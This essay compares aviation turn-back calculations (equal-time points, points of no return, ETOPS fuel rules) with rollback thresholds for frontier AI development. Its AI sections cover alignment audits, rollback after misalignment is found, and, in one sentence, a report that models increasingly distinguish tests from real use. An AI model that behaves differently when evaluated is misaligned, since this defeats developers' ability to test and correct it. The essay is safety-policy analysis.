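# Per-hazard points of no return as a model for AI rollback thresholds

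## Turning back in aviation and in AI development

A twin-engine jet in the middle of an ocean can be two or three hours from the nearest airport. If something goes wrong there, the crew has to turn back or carry on, and flight planners have usually worked out which before departure. They mark a separate point on the route for an engine failure, a loss of cabin pressure and an emergency such as a sick passenger, because the aircraft will fly differently in each case. The crew turns back if the problem occurs before the relevant point and carries on if it occurs after.

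AI developers can face a choice that looks similar. A company that finds a fault in a large AI model it is training or running can go back to an earlier version or repair the current one. Could developers make that choice in advance for each hazard, as flight planners do? A hazard here is a distinct way a flight, a training run or a deployment can go wrong. No developer appears to use this analogy as a procedure, and there are good reasons to suspect that it fails.

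### The equal-time point: which way is quicker

*Don't be all wet*, an article by the flight instructor Neil Singer published by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), gives three broad reasons why a jet might need to reach an airport quickly. In a medical emergency, or any other situation that doesn't affect the aircraft's performance, the crew can stay at cruising altitude. After an engine failure, the remaining engine cannot keep the jet that high, and it drifts down to between 20,000 and 30,000 feet. A loss of cabin pressure can force the crew to descend to 10,000 feet, where people can breathe without an oxygen supply. Airspeed and wind differ at each of these altitudes, so the time to any given airport does as well.

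For each case planners compute an equal-time point (ETP): the place on a route from which flying on to one airport takes as long as turning back to another. The US aviation regulations, in eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols*, have nearly the same definition and specify that the flight times must take account of wind. Wind can move the point a long way. In still air it lies halfway between the two airports. On Singer's sample flight from Goose Bay in Canada to Reykjavik in Iceland, with a strong wind from the west, a jet on one engine needs as long to fly 500 nautical miles back to Goose Bay as to fly more than 800 on to Iceland. (A nautical mile is about 1.85 kilometres.)

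The two airports are often diversion airports, which planners choose before departure as places to land if the flight cannot continue, rather than the departure and destination airports. James Albright, a Gulfstream pilot who writes about flight procedures, works through a business-jet flight from Bedford in Massachusetts to Geneva, with Gander in Newfoundland as the airport behind and Shannon in Ireland as the airport ahead. The flight-planning service put the engine-failure point 1,510 nautical miles from Bedford, the medical point at 1,521 and the depressurisation point at 1,541.

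The three points lie within 31 miles of each other on an ocean leg of more than 1,700 miles, partly because the service had assumed that the crew would descend in a medical emergency, apparently to bring the points together. When Albright recalculated the medical point at normal cruising speed, it moved about 50 miles east. Singer reports that the points are sometimes close together and sometimes far apart. A pilot writing on Code7700 recalls an operator that let crews plot a single point whenever all three fell within 100 nautical miles of each other. It seems sensible for any scheme of this kind, including one for AI, to use separate points only where the hazards would put them in different places.

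### The point of no return: whether return is possible

The point of no return (PNR) is the last place from which an aircraft can turn back and land with its reserve fuel intact. Some pilots, including Albright, prefer the name "point of safe return". The PNR depends on fuel, unlike the equal time point (ETP), which depends on time.

On the Geneva flight, the PNR was 1,161 nautical miles from Bedford, about 350 miles before the first of the equal-time points (ETPs). If an engine fails at 1,300 miles, the jet is past the point of no return and can't get back to Bedford with its reserves intact. The crew should still turn back, because they can reach Gander sooner than Shannon. The PNR is the limit for returning to one particular airport, while an ETP is where one available option becomes better than another.

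Pilots disagree about whether the PNR is useful. In AOPA's *Point of no return*, the aviation writer Barry Schiff argues that it has no practical meaning in civil aviation, because an airliner that reaches it is usually much closer to its destination than to its departure airport, so the crew would rarely want to go back. Albright is less dismissive, but notes that no US regulation requires pilots to compute it.

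Schiff's argument assumes there is an airport ahead, and preferably more than one, so flights to remote islands are an exception. *PNR (1)*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, describes calculating the point of no return as essential for these flights. It adds that crews must recalculate the planned point in flight because fuel consumption may differ from the plan. ICAO's *Annex 6*, the international standard for operating aircraft, has a definition that suits this case: the last point from which an aircraft can still reach both its destination and an available diversion airport along the way. Past that point, the crew has to continue to the island even if the weather there is bad.

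### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of development and notes that they overlap in practice. Going back means something different at each stage. Rollback is the general term for returning a training run to an earlier checkpoint or replacing a deployed model with an earlier version. The alternative is to fix forward, by repairing the fault with further training, a patch or added safeguards.

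Pre-training comes first, once developers have gathered and cleaned the data. The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At intervals the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the training state from which training can resume. Rolling back at this stage means loading an earlier checkpoint and resuming training from there, usually after changing whatever caused the problem. The developer loses the computing time spent since that checkpoint, which can be expensive, but the model has had almost no effect outside the company yet.

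In post-training, which comes next, developers refine the model, for instance by training it on chosen examples or rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. A rollback here means discarding some or all of this refinement. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, by the researcher Sam Bowman, makes such rollbacks a central part of a plan for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Under this plan, developers would audit the model at several points during post-training. If they found warning signs, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They would do the same if the signs appeared after deployment. The trigger is well-informed experts' judgement that the model is less well aligned than they expected,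 or has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. The essay doesn't give a computed turn-back point.

Many developers use a new model inside the company before anyone else has access to it. Staff may have it write software or help with research, including research on the next model. To roll back, the company switches its staff to an older model. But the code the newer model wrote is still in the company's systems, and somebody has to decide whether to trust it. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about this internal use.

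Developers often release a model to a small group of customers or testers first, then widen access. During a staged release, the developer can roll back by withdrawing the model from the group that has it, which affects fairly few people. After general release, anyone can use the model through an app or an interface that lets other companies build products on it. The developer still holds the weights and can swap in an older version, perhaps quickly, but customers may by then depend on the new one, and nobody can take back the answers it has given.

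Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Bengio and colleagues state that such models cannot be recalled. The developer can stop offering the download, but copies remain on other people's machines, where users can remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights has the clearest point of no return of all the stages, and that point is the same for every hazard.

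### Why set a threshold beforehand

A threshold fixed in advance ties a measurable condition to an action before anyone knows whether the condition will arise. A clear example from aviation is V1, the speed during take-off beyond which the pilot can no longer begin to brake and still stop in the distance available. Under US regulations, V1 is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue and climb away safely after an engine failure. Pilots calculate it for every take-off from the aircraft's weight, the location and the weather. Sober Build Engineer's *Running the Pre-Release-Roll Numbers* (2012) explains that once the crew has called out V1, the pilot takes off even if an engine falls off.

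This should be settled early because people decide badly in the moment. Code7700's *Rethinking V1* (2021) discusses a pilot who was still making up her mind after a loud rumble and vibration during take-off, with what looked like plenty of runway left. It attributes her indecision to training that teaches pilots to make the decision at decision speed rather than before it.

An AI company has days or weeks to decide where a pilot has seconds, so money and rivalry are a greater worry than startle. Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. A company that has spent months on a training run and announced a launch has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. A rule written in advance does not remove that temptation, but it allows at least those who have seen the rule to notice when the company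 gives in.

An obvious objection to setting thresholds early is that a company then knows less about the model they are for. Carnegie Endowment (2024) accepts this about what it calls tripwires, which companies and others set by educated guess and refine over time. It argues that since companies do not wait for thorough analysis before scaling up their systems, they should not wait for it before committing to precautions. This is persuasive as far as it goes, but it leaves open how to tell whether a company has moved a threshold because it learned more or because the threshold became inconvenient.

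Developers already set some thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing for severe risks and responding to them. These frameworks commonly include capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires a set response. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a related scheme in which a company adds safety measures if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, then estimates the risk again. The company can set several thresholds to trigger different measures.

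Rules like these mostly govern whether to go ahead, often through a pre-release gate, a test that a model must pass before it is deployed or used inside the company. Going back gets less attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Meta's policy clearly commits to halting development at a critical level of risk, but recommended adding the missing conditions and process for withdrawing a model already in use.

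### The analogy and two doubts about it

Nobody appears to have proposed computing separate turn-back points for AI hazards on the aviation model. The nearest precedent is probably the Sober Build Engineer essay, which compares V1 with decisions about software releases and is not about AI. Other borrowings from aviation are more general. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for lessons in how aviation, nuclear energy, food and pharmaceuticals manage risk. Writing about AI already uses "point of no return" in a different sense. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability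 to reduce it significantly. This definition concerns society as a whole, whereas a rollback threshold concerns one model and one fault.

If the analogy works, both aviation points should have a counterpart in AI development. The choice between rolling back and fixing forward resembles the choice at an equal-time point. The point of no return (PNR) would be the last moment when a rollback still leaves things in an acceptable state. A developer with no tested repair available is somewhat like the crew bound for a remote island, for whom Schiff's reason to ignore the PNR does not hold.

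One doubt about applying this model to AI is that AI hazards are poorly characterised. A flight planner can compute an engine-failure point from the handbook figures for one-engine performance and the wind forecast. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. They also find that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which an engine cannot do. Bowman expects the understanding behind early alignment work to look more like today's machine-learning engineering than today's aerospace engineering. A threshold based on such uncertain inputs may be little better than a guess.

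The other doubt is that a rollback can leave harm behind. A jet's emergency ends when it turns back and lands safely, but a company that restores last month's model perfectly can still face stolen data, flawed code in other people's products, or a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer. This residual harm, which remains after a rollback is complete, tends to grow with the response time, measured from the start of the fault to the end of the rollback. Because the response time includes any period when the fault goes unnoticed, the point of no return for some hazards might pass before anyone knows there is a decision to make.

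Bowman is more hopeful on this point. Bowman's key hypothesis is that if an early human-level system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the problem before the harm occurred, though perhaps only after deployment. He limits the claim to systems not yet far beyond human ability and expects it to start failing above that level.

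## Computing a separate turn-back point for each failure

To compute a turn-back point, a flight planner needs to know only distances, speeds and, for the point of no return, fuel. A failure changes the speeds and the rate at which the engines burn fuel, so planners put new numbers into the same formula for each failure. Knowing what the calculation requires makes it easier to judge whether AI hazards are too poorly understood for turn-back points.

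The calculation uses ground speed, which is the aircraft's speed over the earth. It equals the airspeed (the speed through the surrounding air) plus any tailwind or minus any headwind. Pilots measure both speeds in knots, or nautical miles per hour, and all miles in this section are nautical miles. A jet with an airspeed of 400 knots and a 50-knot headwind covers 350 miles in an hour. If it turns round, the wind becomes a tailwind and the jet covers 450 miles in an hour.

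### The equal-time point

Take two airports a distance D apart, one behind the aircraft and one ahead, and let d be the distance from the airport behind to the ETP. Flying time is distance divided by ground speed, and at the ETP the two flying times are equal:

```
d / GS_back = (D − d) / GS_ahead
```

Solving for d gives:

```
d = D × GS_back / (GS_back + GS_ahead)
```

This formula does not include fuel, so a jet with half-empty tanks has the same ETP as one with full tanks flying at the same speeds. The first jet may not have enough fuel to reach either airport from there.

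Wind does matter, because it raises one ground speed and lowers the other. If the airspeed is V and there is a steady headwind w on the way out, GS_back is V + w and GS_ahead is V − w. The formula then becomes:

```
d = (D / 2) × (1 + w / V)
```

Wind moves the ETP towards the airport it is blowing from. A headwind pushes the ETP past halfway, because the crew must be closer to the airport ahead before a slow flight into the wind takes less time than a fast flight home. A tailwind has the opposite effect. Mikolčić (2020), in *Navigacijska priprema rute proračunom značajnih putnih točaka*, a University of Zagreb thesis on route planning, calculates the ETP for a 1,000-mile route at 250 knots. It is 560 miles out with a 30-knot headwind and 440 miles out with a 30-knot tailwind.

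The size of the shift depends on the ratio of wind to airspeed, so a failure that slows the aircraft moves the point if there is wind but not in still air.

In *Engine out / Decompression ETP's/CP's* (2001), the forum user jalbert asked other pilots why they compute separate equal-time points (ETPs), since a failure slows the aircraft in both directions and the place where the two times match should stay the same. Another pilot replied with an example of a 1,000-mile leg and a 50-knot headwind. At a normal airspeed of 400 knots, the jet makes 450 knots going back and 350 going on, so the ETP is 562.5 miles out and either airport is 75 minutes away. On one engine the airspeed drops to 330 knots and the ground speeds to 380 and 280, which moves the ETP to about 576 miles, with either airport 91 minutes away. The ETP moves because the same wind is now a larger fraction of the airspeed.

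The difference is only 13 miles. The crew flies out at normal speed whatever happens later, so they pass the first point after about 96 minutes and the second just over two minutes after that. If an engine fails at 562.5 miles and the crew carries on because they are using the wrong point, they will land about 94 minutes after the failure, whereas turning back would have taken 89. On these numbers, jalbert's doubt was reasonable. The pilot who replied added that stronger winds or a bigger loss of speed would move the point further, and that the example ignores any change of altitude.

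The wind usually changes along a long route, so Mikolčić works inward from both ends, matching flying times. In one example, an aircraft with an airspeed of 200 knots flies three legs of 270, 550 and 300 miles, each with its own wind. Flying home from the end of the first leg takes 1.29 hours, and flying to the destination from the start of the last leg takes 1.54 hours. To make these times equal, the planner moves the first point a quarter of an hour into the middle leg, which is 46 miles at the speed for flying back. The remaining 504 miles of the middle leg lie between two points with equal flying times to their respective airports, and the simple formula divides this stretch. The ETP is 549 miles from the start.

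### What each failure changes

For each kind of failure, manufacturers work out how an aircraft should fly to cover the most distance on the least fuel. After an engine loss, according to *The Great Escape* (Albright, 2018), the crew turns towards the diversion airport and sets the remaining engine to a specified power, such as the most it can sustain continuously. They hold altitude while the speed falls to a set drift-down speed, then descend. On the flight from Bedford to Geneva, the planning service assumed the jet would fly at 30,000 feet if it turned back and 31,000 feet if it continued.

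Albright notes that most flight-planning programs let the user choose whether to assume a descent to 10,000 or 15,000 feet after a loss of cabin pressure. At 15,000 feet, the aircraft can stay in the air longer and passengers don't need extra oxygen, but the pilots must keep their masks on. The turn-back point therefore depends partly on whether the user is willing to have the pilots fly on oxygen.

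A jet burns more fuel per mile at low altitude because the air is denser. *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching involving Israel Aircraft Industries Westwind* (2017), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on an air ambulance jet that ditched off Norfolk Island, gives figures for one aircraft type. At 14,000 feet, a depressurised Westwind flying for maximum range has an airspeed of 272 knots and burns about 20 pounds of fuel a minute. For normal cruise, the investigators used 400 knots and 23 pounds a minute. In still air, the depressurised jet burns about 28 per cent more fuel per mile, even though it burns less per minute.

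On the Geneva flight, the planning service got only the medical emergency wrong, although that should be the easiest case because it changes neither speed nor altitude.

Gander and Shannon are 1,722 miles apart. The wind was from the west, so all the equal-time points were closer to Gander than to Shannon. The service put the engine-loss point at 686 miles from Gander, the medical point at 697 and the depressurisation point at 717. Its medical figure assumed an unnecessary descent to 20,000 feet.

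Albright's correction, worked by hand, used the normal airspeed of 451 knots. The flight plan listed an average tailwind of 62 knots, but this covered the whole flight, so he looked up the winds for the ocean legs. He settled on 67 knots for the flight back and 51 for the flight on, which gave ground speeds of 384 and 502 knots:

```
d = 1,722 × 384 / (384 + 502) = 746 miles from Gander
```

The shift of about 50 miles makes the medical point the last of the three instead of the middle one.

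To see how much harm the error could do, suppose a passenger has a heart attack just after the jet passes the service's medical point. A crew that trusts the printed figure continues to Shannon, which takes a little over two hours at Albright's speeds, even though Gander is about 14 minutes closer. The difference might matter a great deal to the passenger, but it is small given that the assumption was off by well over 10,000 feet.

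The flying times vary much more than the positions do. At the corrected medical point, either airport is just under two hours away. The flight takes about 2 hours 36 minutes from the engine-loss point and about three hours from the depressurisation point. Albright plots a single ETP on his chart for all three, which seems adequate for deciding which way to turn. But a crew looking only at that mark would not see that reaching an airport could take an hour longer in one emergency than in another.

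### The point of no return

The simplest derivation of the PNR starts from what Mikolčić calls safe endurance, the time an aircraft can stay in the air without using its reserve. Call this E, and let T be the time spent flying out. The time left for flying home is E − T, and the distance is the same both ways:

```
T × GS_out = (E − T) × GS_home
```

Solving for T and multiplying by the outbound speed gives the distance to the PNR:

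```
d = E × GS_out × GS_home / (GS_out + GS_home)
```

Swapping the two ground speeds doesn't change the PNR. A headwind out and a tailwind home therefore give the same distance as the reverse, and both give a shorter distance than still air because the aircraft spends longer flying against the wind than with it. An aircraft with five hours of safe endurance and an airspeed of 200 knots has its PNR at 500 miles in still air and at 492 miles with a 25-knot wind in either direction. Mikolčić gets 490 and 472.5 miles for the two directions only by rounding the flying times before multiplying. The same wind would shift an ETP by a sixteenth of the distance between the airports, so wind affects the ETP much more.

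A single endurance figure works only if the engines burn fuel at the same rate throughout. After a failure they usually don't, so it is better to count fuel per mile. If the fuel flow on the way out is f_out, each mile out uses f_out / GS_out. It also adds a mile to the trip home, which uses f_home / GS_home. The PNR is where these costs have used up the available fuel, F:

```
d = F / (f_out / GS_out + f_home / GS_home)
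```

This formula reduces to the endurance formula when the two fuel flows are equal. Mikolčić applies it to an aircraft that returns at a different altitude. With 40,000 kilograms of fuel available, and burning 27.27 kilograms a mile going out and 30.56 coming back, the aircraft can go 692 miles before turning. The thesis mistakenly labels this distance the "critical point", which is another name for the ETP. A crew who made the same mistake would use a fuel limit to decide which airport was quicker to reach.

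F is considerably less than the fuel in the tanks. In another of Mikolčić's examples, a light aircraft carries 390 litres of usable fuel. The pilot subtracts 60 litres for the fixed reserve, 10 for taxiing and 11 for the climb, then divides the rest by 1.15 for extra margin. This leaves 269 litres, enough to go about 440 miles and return. A pilot willing to land with empty tanks could go about 600.

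So a crew past the PNR may still be able to get back by using fuel they kept in reserve because the rules required it or out of caution. The ATSB acknowledges that crews who pass the PNR and then find they can't land at the destination sometimes divert anyway and arrive with less than the required reserve.

The formula also assumes a particular route home. The service's PNR for the Geneva flight is valid only if the jet flies straight back. Albright warns that controllers would offer that direct route only to an aircraft in an emergency. A crew returning because a passenger had changed plans would have to take a longer route and turn back sooner.

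### Three failures, three points of no return

To find the PNR for a failure, planners assume that the failure happens at the moment the aircraft turns back, so the flight out is normal and only the flight home is slower or uses more fuel.

A hypothetical jet has 20,000 kilograms of fuel available after reserves. It flies out at a ground speed of 350 knots and burns 2,500 kilograms an hour, or 7.14 kilograms a mile. The table gives its PNR for three kinds of return and, for comparison, its ETP on a leg of 2,000 miles.

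| Flight home | Ground speed home | Fuel flow home | Fuel per mile home | PNR | ETP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 450 kt | 2,500 kg/h | 5.6 kg | 1,575 miles | 1,125 miles |
| One engine | 380 kt | 2,300 kg/h | 6.1 kg | 1,516 miles | 1,152 miles |
| Depressurised | 300 kt | 3,000 kg/h | 10.0 kg | 1,167 miles | 1,111 miles |

(The equal-time points assume airspeeds of 400, 330 and 270 knots. The outbound headwind is 50 knots in the first two cases and 30 in the third, since winds are often weaker lower down.)

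The three equal-time points (ETPs) lie within 41 miles of each other, while the points of no return (PNRs) are spread over more than 400. A failure slows the aircraft whether it turns back or continues, so most of the effect on the ETP cancels out. In the depressurised case, the weaker wind also offsets the lower airspeed. The PNR calculation has no such offsets, because the aircraft has a fixed amount of fuel and has already burned some at the normal rate. Every extra kilogram burned per mile on the way back therefore moves the PNR closer to the departure airport.

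The engine failure moves the PNR by only 59 miles, because one engine burns less fuel per hour, which makes up for much of the lost speed. The depressurised jet is slower and also burns more fuel. ATSB gives the same order as a general rule, with the PNR for a loss of pressure coming first, then those for an engine failure and normal flight.

If a crew computes only the earliest point and applies it to everything, they may think they are committed to the destination when they can still turn back. The operator of the jet that ditched took a similar approach, instructing captains in its manual to base the PNR on the most critical case. The ATSB objected that the PNR for normal flight is just as important and that crews need it more often, mainly because of bad weather at the destination. In the illustrative example, a crew 1,400 miles out who hear that fog has closed the destination can still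 go home. If they had computed only the depressurised point, they would believe they had been committed to the destination for the last 233 miles. Turning back would be risky, since a loss of pressure soon after the turn would leave them without enough fuel to get home, but it may well be a better risk than trying to land in fog on an island with one airport.

The PNR gives a stronger reason than the ETP to treat hazards separately, although Schiff ranks the ETP higher in the AOPA article and is probably right to do so for an airliner with airports at both ends of an ocean leg. If AI development works similarly, a fault that slows rollback and repair about equally would not much change which is quicker. Developers might then be able to use one rule for choosing between them across several hazards, but still need a separate limit for each hazard on how late a rollback can work. This is only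 a guess from the arithmetic of fuel, and it assumes that some quantity in AI development runs down as fuel does.

### An airport off the route

So far the airports have been at the two ends of a line. On many ocean routes, a third airport lies well off to one side and is closer than either end when the aircraft is near the middle. The planner then needs two ETPs for each kind of failure, one between the airport behind and the one at the side, and another between the one at the side and the airport ahead, which makes six points for three kinds of failure.

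Albright works through the medical case for a westbound flight from Shannon towards Gander that passes south of Iceland at an airspeed of 492 knots. Shannon and Keflavik, in Iceland, are 798 miles apart, and with a 20-knot wind from the west the usual formula gives an ETP 415 miles from Shannon. Keflavik and Gander are 1,367 miles apart, and with a 10-knot wind their ETP is 697 miles from Keflavik.

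Each of these places lies on a straight line between two airports, not on the route. From each one, the planner draws a second line at right angles to the first and marks where it crosses the route. Before the first mark the crew would return to Shannon, between the two marks they would turn north to Keflavik, and after the second they would continue to Gander. Albright suggests adding arrows that point to the airports, so that a crew in trouble can see at once which way to go.

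The right angle is used because, in still air, the points with equal flying times to two airports lie on the perpendicular bisector of the line joining them. SKYbrary's *Critical Point (CP)*, an article in an online library of aviation safety, gives a more careful way to allow for wind. The planner finds where the bisector crosses the route and works out the flying time from there to either airport on one engine. The planner then calculates how far the wind would carry the aircraft in that time, for example 40 miles in a two-hour diversion with a 20-knot wind, and moves the bisector that far upwind. The ETP is where the shifted line crosses the route.

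A third airport can greatly shorten the flying time to a diversion airport. In a training note, Scott International Procedures describes a correction to an eastbound flight plan that made Santa Maria, in the Azores, the en-route diversion airport. This cut the flying time to either diversion airport by nearly an hour.

But sometimes the third airport doesn't help. Albright describes a more southerly route with especially strong winds in the north, where Shannon or Gander is always quicker to reach than Keflavik. The two points are then in the wrong order, because the crew would pass the place where Gander becomes quicker than Keflavik before the place where Keflavik becomes quicker than Shannon. Scott International Procedures tells pilots to check the order for the engine-failure, pressurisation and medical cases. This seems wise, since winds and speeds differ with altitude and an airport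 could be useful in only some of these emergencies.

The PNR also has a version for airports off the route. SKYbrary's *Last Point of Diversion (LPD)* defines it as the furthest point along the route from which the aircraft can still divert to one and arrive with safe reserves. To find it, the planner extends the route past the destination to the place where the aircraft would be down to its reserve fuel. The last point of diversion is where the distance to that imaginary place equals the distance to the diversion airport. The two distances take the same amount of fuel if the aircraft uses the same fuel per mile on both and there is no wind. The planner then has to correct for wind.

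Doing these calculations by hand is slow. Australia's aviation regulator told ATSB that an average candidate in its airline pilot exam spends 15 to 20 minutes on a single PNR question, which carries more marks than any other kind. A well-prepared candidate spends 10 to 12 minutes on an ETP question. Some pilots instead use a "how-goes-it" chart, which plots the fuel on board and the fuel needed to reach the diversion airport from each waypoint against distance flown. The PNR is roughly where the two lines cross. Most of the operator's Westwind pilots, including the captain of the jet that ditched, did not use these charts and said nobody had taught them how.

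The investigators computed several points of no return (PNRs) for that flight, a 1,450-mile trip from Apia in Samoa to Norfolk Island. The crew could divert to Nadi in Fiji or Nouméa in New Caledonia, both off the route. With normal flight throughout, the PNR for Nouméa was 25 miles past a waypoint named DOLSI. The PNR for Nadi would have been 114 miles past DOLSI if the aircraft had not needed extra fuel to circle there before landing. That night, aircraft diverting to Nadi needed enough fuel to circle for 60 minutes, which moved the PNR to 35 miles before DOLSI. A crew unaware of this requirement would have put their last chance to divert to Nadi 149 miles too far along the route, or 27 minutes too late.

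## How the calculations decide whether a flight may leave, and where they fail

A crew can turn the right way at an equal-time point (ETP) and still run out of fuel before landing. So before departure, airlines flying remote routes have to show that the aircraft could reach an airport from the worst point on the route after any of several listed failures. If it couldn't, the flight needs more fuel, a different route or another diversion airport before it can leave.

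In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets these rules for extended operations, or ETOPS. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) counts a twin-engine airline flight as extended if its planned route includes a point more than 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport on one engine in still air. For passenger jets with three or four engines, the figure is 180 minutes. The international rules are similar, and ICAO's *EDTO Gap Assessment State Implementation Worksheet* also requires fuel for a critical scenario and a fresh check of the diversion airports before the flight passes its time threshold.

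### Fuel for the worst case

eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* set out the fuel test. An extended flight must meet the ordinary fuel rules and also carry enough to reach a diversion airport in the worst of three cases: the cabin loses pressure, the cabin loses pressure and an engine fails at the same moment, or an engine fails on its own. Planners assume that the failure happens at the most critical point of the route, which is normally the ETP for that failure. Whichever case needs the most fuel is the critical fuel scenario.

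On its 2,000-mile leg, the hypothetical jet from the previous section needs about 3 hours and 7,000 kilograms of fuel to reach either airport after an engine failure at the ETP. After a loss of pressure, it needs about 3.7 hours and 11,100 kilograms. If it also lost an engine, and flew at an airspeed of 260 knots while burning 2,700 kilograms an hour, it would need about 10,400 kilograms. That is less than it needs after a loss of pressure alone, because running one engine saves more fuel than the slower flight adds. Other speeds could reverse the order, so planners have to check every case.

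They then assume headwinds 5 per cent stronger and tailwinds 5 per cent weaker than forecast. For icing they add the larger of two amounts: the extra fuel the jet would burn because of ice on the airframe during a tenth of the forecast icing period, or the fuel for running the anti-ice systems throughout it. They add another 5 per cent to the fuel because worn engines burn more, unless the airline monitors its aircraft for this. The jet must also have enough fuel to circle for 15 minutes at 1,500 feet above the diversion airport, fly an instrument approach and land.

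| Fuel needed at the critical point | Kilograms |
| --- | --- |
| Flight to the diversion airport after a loss of pressure | 11,110 |
| Wind 5 per cent worse than forecast | 70 |
| Icing (assumed) | 300 |
| Engine wear, 5 per cent | 570 |
| 15-minute hold, approach and landing (assumed) | 700 |
| Total | 12,750 |

Suppose the ordinary rules require 18,000 kilograms of fuel for this flight, enough to reach the destination, fly for another tenth of the trip time, divert to a nearby airport and circle there for half an hour. When the jet reaches the depressurised ETP, 1,111 miles out, it has burned about 7,900 kilograms and has 10,100 left, but it needs 12,750 to divert from there. The flight can't leave until the airline loads roughly 2,700 kilograms more or finds a closer diversion airport.

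AOPA's sample flight from Goose Bay to Reykjavik has a similar gap between the two tests. If the crew could not land at Reykjavik and flew to the planned alternate airport, they would land with more than 1,700 pounds of fuel. If the cabin lost pressure at the ETP, they would have to fly for 3 hours and 19 minutes at 10,000 feet and land with 685 pounds. Singer calls this acceptable, although the aircraft's normal reserve is 800 to 1,000 pounds.

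A pilot who checked only the ordinary diversion might conclude that the jet had 700 pounds of fuel to spare. Without those 700 pounds, it would still have about 1,000 pounds left after an ordinary diversion, but after a loss of pressure it would run out of fuel just before landing. Pilots call this a "wet footprint". A closer airport would help, and AeroSafety World (2007) suggests Narsarsuaq, in Greenland, as an option for a light jet crossing the North Atlantic.

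For decades the rules did not require this test for jets with three or four engines. These jets had to carry enough oxygen for a loss of pressure, but not the extra fuel to reach an airport at low altitude. FAA (2007), which introduced the current rules, describes a Boeing study of a modern four-engine jet with normal reserves on a 16-hour route. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours into the flight, the jet could not reach its origin or destination at 10,000 feet and would need a suitable airport along the way.

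Such failures were rare, but a Boeing sample of 73 losses of pressure in cruise between 1980 and 2000 included 33 on jets with more than two engines. Regulators had treated the number of engines as the main safeguard on long flights, but extra engines don't help when a cabin loses pressure. If an industry as mature as aviation could leave a well-known failure out of its fuel planning for so long, AI developers should probably expect gaps in any list of hazards they write now.

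### Time limits and diversion airports

An airline also has a maximum diversion time, which the FAA approves for a particular combination of aircraft and engine. For approvals of up to 180 minutes, planners calculate it on one engine in still air. The middle of the hypothetical leg is 1,000 miles from either airport, or just under 182 minutes at 330 knots. An airline with a 180-minute approval couldn't plan this flight using only those two airports, although the last two minutes probably make little difference to safety. The limit applies only to planning, and the FAA accepts that a real diversion may take longer.

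Some emergencies use up supplies other than fuel. A gas such as halon can hold down a cargo fire only while the supply lasts, so manufacturers certify how long each system works. For diversions of up to 180 minutes, planners subtract 15 minutes from the certified time of the most limited system, and the jet must be able to reach the airport in the time left. A 180-minute diversion therefore requires at least 195 minutes of fire suppression.

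Beyond 180 minutes, planners use the forecast wind and temperature. They check fire suppression against a diversion at normal cruising speed, and the other time-limited systems against a diversion at the one-engine speed. On the hypothetical leg, either airport is 150 minutes from the ETP for normal flight, so the fire-suppressing gas must last 165 minutes. If the jet had a fire and also lost cabin pressure, the diversion would take 222 minutes and the gas could run out nearly an hour before landing. The rules don't require planners to consider that combination.

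The industry working group behind these rules defended a similar assumption, that all engines would be running during a cargo fire, by arguing that a fire and an engine failure together were too improbable to plan for. Defense Daily objected that an engine that breaks apart can throw hot metal into the cargo hold and start a fire. The group had recognised this possibility, but pointed out that the metal would also pierce the hold's lining and let the fire-suppressing gas escape, so a bigger supply might not help. That is a fair reply about the gas, but the crew would still face an emergency that the plan does not cover.

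A diversion airport's weather forecast must allow a landing for the whole period from the earliest to the latest time the jet might arrive. Planners apply stricter limits than pilots would on the day, because the weather may get worse after they choose the airport. At an airport with one suitable approach, the FAA recommends adding 400 feet to the height at which pilots must see the runway and one mile to the required visibility. If pilots could normally land there with 200 feet and half a mile, planners would need a forecast of at least 600 feet and a mile and a half. If the airport has separate approaches to two different runways, the FAA recommends adding half as much to each limit.

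The airport also needs firefighters, who can come from a nearby town as long as they are in place when the jet arrives. For diversions beyond 180 minutes, the airline needs a plan for sheltering the passengers and getting them home.

### Updating the plan in flight

The entry point is the place where a flight first goes beyond the normal distance from an airport. Before the flight passes it, the airline must recheck each required diversion airport and tell the crew about any changes. The extra weather margins no longer apply, but the forecast must still allow a landing. If an airport fails this test, the airline can substitute another within the maximum diversion time it could have used for that flight. If it can't find one, the flight may not continue past the entry point.

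After that the rules are much looser. If fog closes a diversion airport when the jet is over the ocean, the crew doesn't have to turn back. The captain and the dispatcher, who helps plan and monitor the flight from the ground, decide together what is safest. They may turn back, choose another airport or carry on. This seems sensible, because most flights never need to divert and a jet near the end of the crossing would gain nothing by going back.

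The captain has final authority throughout the flight and can divert for reasons nobody listed, but the rules limit which reasons count for flying on. After an engine failure on a twin-engine jet, the captain must land at the nearest suitable airport. Under FAA guidance, having enough fuel to go further is not sufficient reason to pass that airport, and neither is more comfortable passenger accommodation or a repair shop elsewhere. AI developers might find these limits easier to copy than the arithmetic. They could rule out a launch date as a reason to keep a faulty model running even if they can't compute a turn-back point.

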